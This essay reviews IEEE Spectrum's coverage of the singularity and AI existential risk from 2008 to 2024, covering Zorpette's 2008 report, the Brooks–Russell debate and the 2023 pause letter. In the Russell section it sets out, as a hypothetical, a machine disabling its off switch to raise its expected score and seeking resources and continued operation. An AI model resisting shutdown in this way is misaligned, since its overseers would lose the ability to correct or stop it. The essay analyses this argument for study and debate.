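# IEEE Spectrum on the singularity and the existential risk of AI, 2008–2024

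## What the magazine said about the singularity in 2008

IEEE Spectrum is the general-interest technology magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body for engineers. It has been published since 1964, and its 2022 About page gave its mission as keeping more than 400,000 IEEE members informed about technology. Staff editors and reporters write part of the magazine, and outside specialists write the rest. According to its standing notice, writers are responsible for what they write, and no article states an official position of the IEEE. The magazine published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. It returned to the subject of very powerful machines in 2023, when prominent researchers began to warn that AI might end humanity.

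The singularity is a predicted break in history after machines exceed human intelligence and build still better machines. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the range and flexibility of human intelligence. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

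People who believe in one of these things often believe in several, but they are separate claims. A machine might outthink everyone without being conscious, and a superintelligence could be dangerous even if nobody ever uploads a mind. Dismissing digital immortality therefore doesn't address the risk of extinction.

### Zorpette's case against the believers

The special report opened with an essay by Glenn Zorpette, a member of the magazine's staff. *The Singularity* (2008), a notice of the issue on a biology blog, calls him a Spectrum editor. By 2022 he was the magazine's editorial director for content development.

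Zorpette (2008) begins *Waiting for the Rapture* by saying that people in every culture have wanted to escape death, and that readers should remember this when they meet people who expect to upload their consciousness in the next several decades. He describes the supposed mechanism fairly: engineers build a computer smarter than a human, it designs a smarter one, the time between generations shrinks from years to weeks, and the resulting supply of cheap intelligence sets off explosive economic growth. His main opponent is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had concluded that some people alive at the time would live indefinitely. Zorpette asks why a mere journalist should question that, and answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." He argues that believers extrapolate carelessly, misunderstand neuroscience, physiology and philosophy, and above all pick dates close enough to save themselves.

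Zorpette's "we all know" is not an argument, and he offers no figures. He left the figures to his contributors, so it is fairest to judge his reasons together with their essays.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, makes the fullest case against extrapolation in *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008). He denies that technology is speeding up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point to the information age, the birth-control pill and little else. Even if innovation had accelerated, he argues, Moore's Law (the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months) describes one industry that spent heavily to keep up with it, and doesn't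 justify assuming that biology or nanotechnology will follow the same curve.

One of Nordmann's examples is the speed of links between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the link would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that this projection ignores the great concentration needed to send the bits. The two data points also fit both linear and exponential growth, and neither gives 2020. At eight bits a letter, ordinary speech is roughly 6,000 bits a minute. If the rate keeps rising by the same amount each year, it reaches about 170 bits a minute by 2020. If it keeps multiplying by twenty every four years, it passes speech around 2013.

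The complaint about extrapolation therefore applies to people who extend curves, but mostly not to Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote the boldest forecast in the issue. Hanson agrees that world output grew steadily from 1950 to 2003 with little sign of acceleration, and expects a break from that trend for other reasons.

The neuroscientific objections are more damaging. John Horgan, the author of *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), is a science writer who recalls once working for Spectrum, in a passage quoted by the website Mind Matters. He explains how believers in the singularity estimate the brain's computing power: a quadrillion synapses, each processing an average of ten electrical spikes a second, perform ten quadrillion operations a second. Supercomputers should pass that rate within a decade. Horgan accepts the hardware forecast, but he doubts that spikes are the brain's only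 form of computation, or that anyone knows how the brain turns them into a mind. "No one has the foggiest notion," the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel told him. Another of Horgan's sources, the neurobiologist Steven Rose, suspects that genetic and hormonal processes also compute, which could make the brain's true capacity many orders of magnitude higher.

In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi (2008), neuroscientists who specialize in consciousness, point out that there was still no working model of how the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* functions. It has only 302 nerve cells, and scientists had mapped its complete wiring more than two decades earlier, in 1986. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons. Koch and Tononi expect conscious machines eventually, but not through brain simulation in the next few decades.

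All of this counts heavily against a near date for uploading, but much less against machines that outthink people, which need not copy a brain. Zorpette calls the conscious machine central to every version of the singularity, whereas Vinge's definition requires only intelligence. And if everything researchers know about how the brain creates consciousness "adds up to almost nothing", as Zorpette puts it, then his illustrative 400 years is no better supported than Kurzweil's few decades.

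In Koch and Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on how much information a system generates as a single whole. A camera chip can enter an enormous number of states, but it is only a million separate light detectors, so the chip as a whole has no experience. A person looking at a dark screen, by contrast, rules out countless other experiences at once. To test a machine for consciousness, they proposed showing it a picture, such as a frame of a liquor-store robbery from the film *Repo Man*, and asking what was going on. No program came close in 2008. AI systems now describe such pictures routinely, but they gained this ability without a theory of the brain, and whether any of them is conscious is still an open question.

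The last reason, and the one Zorpette relies on most, is the dates. People who badly want to live forever may still be right about computers, but their motive can reduce the credit due to a judgment offered without evidence. Richard Jones, who wrote the issue's essay on nanotechnology, makes this better version of the point in the comments under *Coming soon (or not)*, a 2008 post on his blog. He finds it interesting to suggest that medicine might someday arrest aging, but he says that someone who tells potential donors it will happen in time to save them had better have "some pretty strong evidence".

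The argument from motive does not apply to a forecast that doesn't promise everlasting life. Zorpette grants that some versions of the singularity leave out "the life-everlasting stuff". Hanson's is one of them. He thinks copying would make robots immortal in principle, but that few robots could afford it.

Zorpette agrees with much of what he mocks. In his view the brain is simply a computer, though a strange and extremely capable one. Most mathematical philosophers conclude that a machine could re-create all its functions, including consciousness, and he adds, "It's a matter of time." He expects computers to become "really and truly ridiculously powerful" and electronics to fuse with biology. He objects to the promise of immortality and to a timetable that suits the people who drew it up.

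Zorpette's essay mentions danger from machines in only one sentence, about science-fiction writers who have imagined humankind as the prey of "synthetic savants". He neither argues that this is impossible nor asks how likely it is. In 2008, doubting the singularity did not yet mean doubting the risk of extinction, so anyone who cites his essay as an early dismissal of existential risk is projecting a later debate onto it.

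### The essays on the other side, and what they made of danger

Zorpette wrote that, with a few exceptions, his contributors were not on record as either embracing or rejecting singularity dogma. This slightly overstates their neutrality, since Vinge had launched the movement, Hanson had already written on machine intelligence and economic growth, and Jones had argued against rigid nanomachines in his book *Soft Machines*. None of the listed essays is by Kurzweil, though he appears in a short article by Tekla Perry about a student who had worked with him. Still, two of the outside essays argue that a break is coming, and one of them is the last in the issue.

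Hanson (2008), in *Economics Of The Singularity*, reads economic history as long stretches of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, world output doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. He writes that another jump of similar size would have the economy doubling "in somewhere from a week to a month".

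Hanson's own figures give a different range, roughly three weeks to three months. Fifteen years is about 5,480 days, which gives a doubling time of 91 days when divided by 60 and 22 days when divided by 250. The economist Arnold Kling (2008) quoted the same words on his blog in the first days of June, so the error was there from the start. It doesn't undermine Hanson's general point, but it does overstate the size of the boom. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, while one that doubles every week grows by a factor of several quadrillion.

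Hanson's date is also rough. He estimates a transition around 2075 by comparing the ten doublings he counts so far in the industrial era with sixteen in a much earlier era of brain growth. But six more doublings at 15 years each would take until the late 2090s. A more serious problem is that his sample is only two jumps, or four if one accepts his more speculative prehistory. Hanson admits that it would be foolish to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but he thinks it would also be foolish to ignore the patterns we see.

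The better half of Hanson's essay explains what could cause a singularity. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he looks for an innovation that replaces human labor. Radical nanotechnology would cheapen only the capital used in manufacturing, which is less than 10 percent of the US economy. His candidate is whole brain emulation, which involves scanning a brain finely enough to record every part of every neuron, modeling how each part turns input into output, and running the model on a computer. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

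He pictures the tasks that humans do best as high ground and the tasks that machines do best as an ocean. So far the water has risen slowly, and it has mostly raised the value of the work still on land. But if machines come close to human ability at a great many tasks at once, the next small rise floods a whole plateau. Machine workers then get cheaper as fast as computers do, and firms can make them far faster than people can raise children. If machines come to do every task best, most people can no longer live on their wages, though owners of land and machine businesses grow rich as fast as the economy grows. His argument does not require machines smarter than people. Kling was not persuaded that emulation would work at all. He argued that a brain depends on the physical experience of its body, so an emulator that had never lived in his body could not use it to catch a baseball.

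Vinge had the last word in *Signs of the Singularity* (2008), where he stood by his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. The extracts in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* list his five routes to it: AI in computers, closer links between people and computers, biomedical improvement of the brain, the internet together with its users, and a worldwide network of embedded processors. He thinks a "hard takeoff" is possible, in which one successful experiment transforms the world within hours. He cites the speed of computer worms and the rise of early humans, who changed things far faster than other animals could. The worm is a poor precedent because it copied itself very quickly but did not become more intelligent.

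Vinge also answered the other contributors. He conceded to Nordmann that using trends for outright forecasts invites embarrassment, but insisted that a few trends at least make the singularity possible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that computation may be the wrong way to think about the brain. Vinge granted that such a fundamental error could prevent the singularity, but replied that the relevant research extends well beyond formal computation.

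These essays discuss danger somewhat more than Zorpette's does. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, Jones (2008) mentions the "gray goo" scenario, in which self-copying machines devour resources without limit. He also reports the reply from the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler and his colleagues that their newer designs use tiny production lines that do not reproduce. Hanson says outright that machine minds could be selfish or even malevolent. He then argues that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us, since wars happen between largely separate groups and nobody fears that short people will murder tall people in their sleep. The comparison is weak because short and tall people are about equally powerful, whereas Hanson's machines would think faster than people, outnumber them and hold key positions of authority.

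Vinge allowed for catastrophes, but as events that might prevent the singularity. Two years later, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) called it the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future. None of these writers tried to estimate the probability of machines wiping people out.

### What the editing did

Hanson and Jones both described how their articles reached print. On his blog, Hanson compared the published opening with the last draft he had sent. He had written that readers "might be" amazed by their grandchildren's economy, which "may follow" a break "just as dramatic as" the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The published version changed "might be" to "would be", said that Hanson "expects" the break, and called it "more dramatic" than either revolution. The magazine also supplied the subtitle, which describes billions of "brainy bugbots"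 stuffed into skyscrapers.

Jones objects that Drexler's rigid gears and motors suit a dry mechanical world, while inside a cell water behaves like thick molasses, molecules batter every component and proteins stick to everything. He expects medical nanobots to look more like biology, and rules out a nanotechnological rapture for the next century. He wrote, a little drily, that his article "ended up with the title" it has. The magazine's summary went further than the title, saying that tiny body-repairing robots "violate the laws of physics", which Jones does not argue. The summary appeared in the press release, which Nanowerk (2008) carried as *The singularity*, and on the issue's contents page.

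The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out the mismatch. The institute has an interest in the dispute because it champions Drexler's approach, but it could quote *Soft Machines*, where Jones writes that he does not think the approach fundamentally contradicts any physical laws. Jones repeated the point in February 2009, writing in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility".

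In both cases, the magazine's presentation was more confident than the writer, about Hanson's forecast and about Jones's doubts. Two cases do not show a policy, and editors often prefer strong wording. The commission may have mattered more. Jones says he was asked to judge whether nanotechnology could contribute to a singularity on Kurzweil's timescale, and what it was likely to achieve in that time. That question tests the version of the idea most open to criticism. After reading the whole issue, Hanson wrote with regret that opponents "rarely connect", and only Vinge responded directly to anyone else. Zorpette had made much the same complaint about the wider debate in his introduction.

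Several writers made the same religious joke, comparing the singularity to the rapture, the end-time event in which Jesus carries off the faithful and leaves the sinners behind. Zorpette says that people have called it "the rapture of the geeks" but doesn't name them. Horgan uses the phrase "the rapture for nerds" and credits the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. *The Singularity*, a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, reprints the closing paragraphs where Horgan does this. A reader commented on Jones's blog post that many of the articles would improve if the editors replaced "the singularity" with "Ray Kurzweil's personal ideas". Jones replied that a mass-circulation magazine will naturally work from the best-selling author, and he defended the comparison with older visions of apocalypse as fair and revealing.

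Fair or not, the comparison of the singularity to religion depends on a promise of salvation. Horgan took the comparison quite seriously, calling the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He told engineers to turn to the "deadly serious problems" that people face as a species. He listed terrorism, nuclear proliferation, overpopulation, poverty, famine, environmental degradation, climate change, resource depletion and AIDS, but not artificial intelligence.

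## Rodney Brooks and Stuart Russell: the fullest case on each side

Spectrum later printed a full-length argument that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in October 2019. The magazine's fullest case for staying calm came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote for the 2008 special report, had a monthly column from 2021 and gave a long interview in 2023. Brooks directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007 and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

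### Brooks on machines and competence

In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) starts from the premise that people are machines, made of billions of biomolecules that obey physics and chemistry. Most believers in the singularity would accept this. If researchers learn the rules that govern the brain, they should in principle be able to reproduce them in silicon and steel, and Brooks expects the result to have real intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. He disagrees with the believers about speed. In Andy Ross's abridgement of the special report, *The Singularity*, Brooks calls the singularity "a period, not an event" and strongly suspects that truly artificial intelligences won't arrive before 2030.

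Brooks lists four abilities that any AGI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He writes that building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100, which is too wide a range to be reassuring.

Brooks instead expected people to put the same technology into their own heads and bodies, and so stay a step ahead of machines. Machines would not take over, he thought, because by then there would be no separate "us" to take over from. His forecast depends on human enhancement maturing before AI does, and so far the opposite has happened. AI has improved enormously, while brain implants remain medical devices for a small number of patients.

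By 2021 Brooks was a regular contributor. *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles* lists 12 monthly columns he wrote from mid-2021 to mid-2022, on subjects from batteries to reusable rockets. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Brooks (2021) offered a rule of thumb that almost every AI system that succeeds in use either has a person in the loop or does a job where mistakes do little harm. For example, people who read a machine translation correct its mistakes as they go, and a robot vacuum that misses a corner does no harm.

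This rule is about reliability and doesn't limit how capable AI can become, despite the subheading's claim that AI won't surpass human intelligence anytime soon. It also implies that if these systems work because somebody catches their errors, a company takes a risk whenever it removes that person to save on wages.

The interview appeared in May 2023 as *Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already*. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model, an AI system that learns from text to predict what comes next. The interviewer, Glenn Zorpette, had written the mocking introduction to the 2008 report and was by then a senior editor. He met Brooks at a summit where Brooks was receiving the IEEE's Founders Medal. Eponymous Pickle's *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023) includes an extract in which Zorpette suggests that Brooks doesn't think GPT-4 makes AGI possible within a decade or so. Brooks replies,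 "You're exactly right."

Brooks's main point was that people mistake performance for competence, a complaint he had already made in the title of *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks 2015). Performance is what a system does on one task, and competence is the wider ability that an observer infers from it. His example is a program, he thinks from Google, that labeled a photograph as people playing Frisbee in the park. Anyone who hears a person say this can assume that the speaker also knows that Frisbees aren't edible, that a throw goes farther than 10 centimeters but less than 10 miles, and whether the game would work in a snowstorm. The program could produce the label without being able to answer questions about any of this. People constantly judge one another's competence from performance and are usually right, but a machine that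 can do one task may lack the related abilities that a person would have.

He thought the public was making this mistake with language models. In *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, Victor Tangermann quotes him as saying that such a model has no "underlying model of the world" and is good at producing what an answer should sound like. Brooks had asked for help with obscure programming problems and lost two or three hours at a time to confident answers, half of them completely wrong. He describes one wrong answer in his March 2023 blog post, *What Will Transformers Transform?*. ChatGPT explained perfectly how to do a task on an older Mac with an Intel chip, but presented the steps as instructions for his new Mac, where they didn't work.

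The distinction is a good one, but it applies to failures as well as successes, so one stupid answer is poor evidence of general inability. In the same post, Brooks passed on an exchange in which ChatGPT got confused about whether a table was too big or too small for a car, and he declared that "GPT-n cannot reason". A person who made this mistake might well be hopeless at reasoning in general, but by Brooks's own argument, nobody can assume the same of a machine. The Frisbee questions are also out of date, since any current chatbot can answer them.

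The interview offers little evidence about existential risk. The four questions listed at the top concern AGI, the valuations of AI companies, self-driving cars and warehouse robots. KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated* shows that when Brooks complained of "disaster hype", he was talking about a prediction that lawyers would disappear within ten years, which he had traced to a single English barrister. He was also an unusual choice to represent expert opinion on timing, since he writes in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that in surveys he usually expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person does.

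### Russell's argument, premise by premise

Russell adapted *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, which came out the same month. So the magazine's strongest warning came from an outside author's new book, while one of its own senior editors conducted the skeptical interview. Still, Spectrum gave Russell plenty of room and an online headline that took his side. The print issue used a milder title, "It's Not Too Soon to Be Wary of AI".

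Russell begins with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. His second premise is that people cannot specify the objective completely and correctly, because they can't write down everything they care about. A machine with superhuman abilities and global reach that pursued the wrong objective would do harm that people could neither anticipate nor prevent. He sees an early case in social media, where algorithms built to maximize clicks learned to manipulate what users want.

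The remaining premise is that such a machine would resist being switched off. Suppose it scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone switches it off first. Its expected score is 0.95. If it can disable the switch, losing 0.01 for the time this takes, its expected score rises to 0.99, so it disables the switch even if it has no wish to live. The calculation assumes that the machine has information about the switch, can get at it, and gets no points for letting people use it.

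Russell concludes that if AI research succeeds in its current form, the result "could well be catastrophic for the human race". He gives neither a date nor a probability. He wants researchers to replace the standard model, which he calls "simply bad engineering", though the article doesn't explain what should take its place.

The weakest point is how well the standard model describes current AI. It fits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to raise a numerical reward. A large language model first learns to predict text, and nobody writes its goals in a formula. But developers then shape its behavior with reinforcement learning, using rewards that only approximate what they want, so Russell's worry about incomplete objectives still applies.

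### The objections, and how well Russell answers them

Russell quickly dismisses a few arguments, such as the one that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. He spends longer on the reply he hears most often from AI researchers, that "we can always just switch it off". He says a superintelligent machine will have thought of that, and that relying on the switch is like expecting to beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares.

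This argument works for the machine Russell describes, but his comparison with AlphaGo shows how much it depends on what the machine can do. AlphaGo is unbeatable at Go, but anyone can still unplug it, because its ability doesn't extend to people or power supplies. Brooks (2017), in an essay on why predictions about AI go wrong, complains that believers give future AI limitless powers, which makes their claims impossible to refute. That is a fair warning about arguments that begin "a superintelligence would already have thought of it", but Russell's argument only requires a machine that can outwit the people guarding the switch.

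Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because humans allow them to. The reply succeeds because a machine could be worse than people at many things and still dominate them, provided it was better at whatever determines who is in charge.

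Other skeptics denied that superhuman AI is possible at all. Russell quotes an AI100 report's claim that superhuman robots are probably not even possible, and he observes that the report offers no evidence for it. Brooks sides with Russell here, writing in 2017 that AGI is of course possible in principle and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise.

Russell also rejects the claim that the danger is too far away to matter. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He adds that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

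The asteroid analogy makes the argument for starting early too easy, because an asteroid's arrival is certain and its physics is known. Someone could accept the point about lead time and still doubt that research done now would suit machines nobody yet knows how to build. That doubt was reasonable in 2019, but it has weakened as the machines have arrived. Even Brooks's range from 2008 supports Russell more than Ng, because an engineer who can't rule out 10 years should not plan on having 100.

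Russell handles the charge of Luddism less evenly. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had said that people fear AI because they don't know what a new technology will do to their livelihoods and sense of self. Russell points out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all raised concerns, and that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control fission. Both points are right, but he also attributes his opponents' views to "tribalism" and "denial", which is an argument from motive like Etzioni's.

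Russell also says that there will be no benefits unless people deal with the risks, and cites nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident. His example shows that accidents greatly reduced the benefits but did not eliminate them. His reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker is stronger. Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to remove serious risks, and Russell replies that safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail.

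The most important objection is that machines will have no dangerous drives unless people build them in. Pinker said that frightening stories about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made the same point about self-preservation. Russell answers with a general form of the off-switch argument. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, so a capable machine will pursue them as steps toward whatever it was built to do. He overstates this when he says the machine will have those "emotions" anyway, since he has shown only that it would behave in similar ways. That is enough to answer LeCun, but it leaves open how strongly real systems pursue objectives.

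Russell uses the orthogonality thesis to answer the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right goals for itself. The thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but to show that the machines people actually build will have bad ones, Russell also needs his premise about faulty objectives.

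He calls Brooks the most explicit critic of the thesis. In 2017, Brooks criticized the story of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns all the matter it can reach into them. Brooks thought no such program could exist in the real world, because a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing for people.

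Russell replies that a machine can understand a problem without caring about it. If the best plan for reaching the goal hurts people, whoever set the goal left out something that people value. The machine may know that they object, but the objection doesn't count toward its score. Russell wins on the logic, because Brooks's argument needs a step from knowledge to motive that he never supplies.

Brooks hints at a stronger argument, that in the real world engineers build machines in stages and would normally notice and fix a system that kept doing stupid, harmful things long before it could subvert a society. Russell's logic doesn't rule this out, but his evidence from social media counts against it, because companies ran those systems on a flawed objective at enormous scale. One of Brooks's own examples also counts against it. People who have just bought an airline ticket see advertisements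 for flights to the same city, which Brooks blames on "poorly designed evaluation functions". He therefore accepts that companies use badly specified objectives, and disputes only that this could continue in a very capable machine.

Brooks also remarks that people lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than humans and have desires of their own, without proving a single theorem about them. This is a neat reply to the hope of proving mathematically that AI is safe, but people were more intelligent than the horses. Russell worries that humans will be the less intelligent species, as chimpanzees are now in relation to us.

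Russell ends by saying that skeptics have failed to explain why superintelligent AI will "necessarily remain under human control". That is a very high standard. A skeptic could reasonably hold that losing control is unlikely without proving it impossible, just as Russell can warn of catastrophe without proving it inevitable. Neither Russell nor Brooks estimates how likely such a catastrophe is.

### Brooks's forecasts in late 2026

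Readers can check Brooks's claims about capability against events, and he has invited them to do so. Since 2018 he has graded a set of dated predictions every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

For robots this is largely fair. Of the four childhood abilities from 2008, machines still lack the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Brooks sees very slow progress on articulated robot hands and expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with that of people beyond 2036. In July, Brooks (2026) reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had shown even a laboratory robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. In November, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, still placed general-purpose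 robots in care homes in an imagined 2036 that depends on progress in safety.

His rule about people in the loop also still holds up well for driverless cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis got past more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they often sent requests for a human to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. The rule looks weaker for software, where AI agents now work for long stretches without anyone checking each step.

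Brooks was wrong about language and reasoning. Machines long ago passed the test of matching a four-year-old's language ability. In 2017 he observed that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and he took this as a sign that AI was far from improving itself. The observation was true then, but AI now writes and corrects large programs. In January 2026 Brooks conceded that coding assistants had made "real progress", while calling the field narrow. But programming is the skill that matters most to the feedback loop behind the singularity, in which AI improves itself.

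His statement that these models cannot reason has fared worst. Brooks repeated it in a later blog post, writing that "LLMs cannot reason at all". Language models have since produced new mathematical proofs, which is reasoning by any ordinary standard. Brooks could say he allowed for this in March 2023, when he wrote that any originality would have to come from "some other sort of engine" attached to the model. Today's systems do combine language models with further training and outside tools. But if every improvement counts as another engine, the claim no longer predicts anything.

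The annual scorecard doesn't record these misses well, because most of its entries concern cars, robots and spaceflight. It shows how slowly robots have improved but little of the faster progress elsewhere. Brooks correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already in print, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models.

Brooks has lately put more weight on how slowly technology spreads. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argued in August 2026 that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up and that reshaping an economy takes decades. When a reader suggested that AI might be faster, he called this the "this time is different" mistake. But chatbots have already spread much faster than his 20-year estimate. Slow adoption would also limit the effect on jobs more than it would limit the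 danger Russell describes, which could come from a single very capable system.

By November his tone about the technology had changed. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed the world for two centuries before it stopped being the best answer to new problems. He writes that they too may reach a limit, but he doesn't know when, or how far they will go first. In 2023 he had been sure that language models would not lead to AGI.

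That admission matters for the argument about control, because much of Brooks's calm depended on machines being weak. He once told the interviewer Martin Ford that he had no fear of superintelligence arriving soon, because nobody had yet built anything to match an insect. That reassurance weakens as machines improve. But his mistakes about capability don't prove Russell right, because a very capable machine need not pursue a fixed objective or resist being switched off. In a *Newsweek* interview that his company republished as *The Myth Buster*, Brooks insists that humans must stay in the loop and retain agency over machines. Russell wants that too, but he thinks it will require rebuilding the foundations of AI.

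## How the magazine reported the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

Russell's 2019 warning to Spectrum's readers became front-page news in spring 2023, when two public appeals appeared about two months apart.

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signers learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

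The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It says the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs don't act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit the results. Other AI research could continue. There was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested in its FAQs that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation.

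Much of the letter is about ordinary regulation, with requests for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The questions near the top are broader, covering propaganda, lost jobs, and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

The letter is dated 22 March but made the news a week later. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported the early signatories for *Fortune* in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Someone had shared the text on social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added false signatures, so for a few days a name on the list was weak evidence that the person had signed. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

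The second appeal came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. It was a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not propose a pause, a regulator or a deadline. Many people had signed the pause letter because they liked the parts that weren't about extinction, but the new statement addressed only that risk.

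### Six engineers and their reasons

Margo Anderson reported on the pause letter for Spectrum in April 2023, under the headline "'AI Pause' Open Letter Stokes Fear and Controversy". She quoted six IEEE members, nearly all of whom were concerned about misuse, bias or missing regulation. Only one, Jorge Higuera, mentioned superintelligent AI. Anderson also included criticism of the letter from the AI-ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and wrote herself that "sensationalism" serves the real problems poorly.

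A reader could conclude, roughly correctly, that the people who signed a letter about losing control of civilization were mostly worried about something else.

Over the following weeks, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) put the same question to a larger group for *Why They're Worried*. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers in person. People without time for an interview could fill in a form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. They all read and approved how the paper represented them.

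Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he saw from the main names on the letter that it might have a public impact. Most of them wanted the letter to attract attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down, others wanted regulators to act, and others wanted the public to understand the technology better.

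A few interviewees shared the institute's fear for human survival, but many cared far more about existing problems. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who worried about political polarization and better phishing emails. Most interviewees brought up jobs. Others talked about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, the treatment of low-paid workers who label data, and the growing power of a few companies. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was the clearest exception. He argued that if powerful AI had even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind, nobody should pursue it.

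So Anderson's one in six does not look like a distortion. But it is weak evidence about the thousands of other signers, because it depends on people who chose to answer. The students' paper is weak evidence for the same reason, and they admit it is weak. Struckman and Kupiec also describe opinion in the interviews mostly with words like "few", "several" and "many", so nobody can work out from them what share of signers feared extinction.

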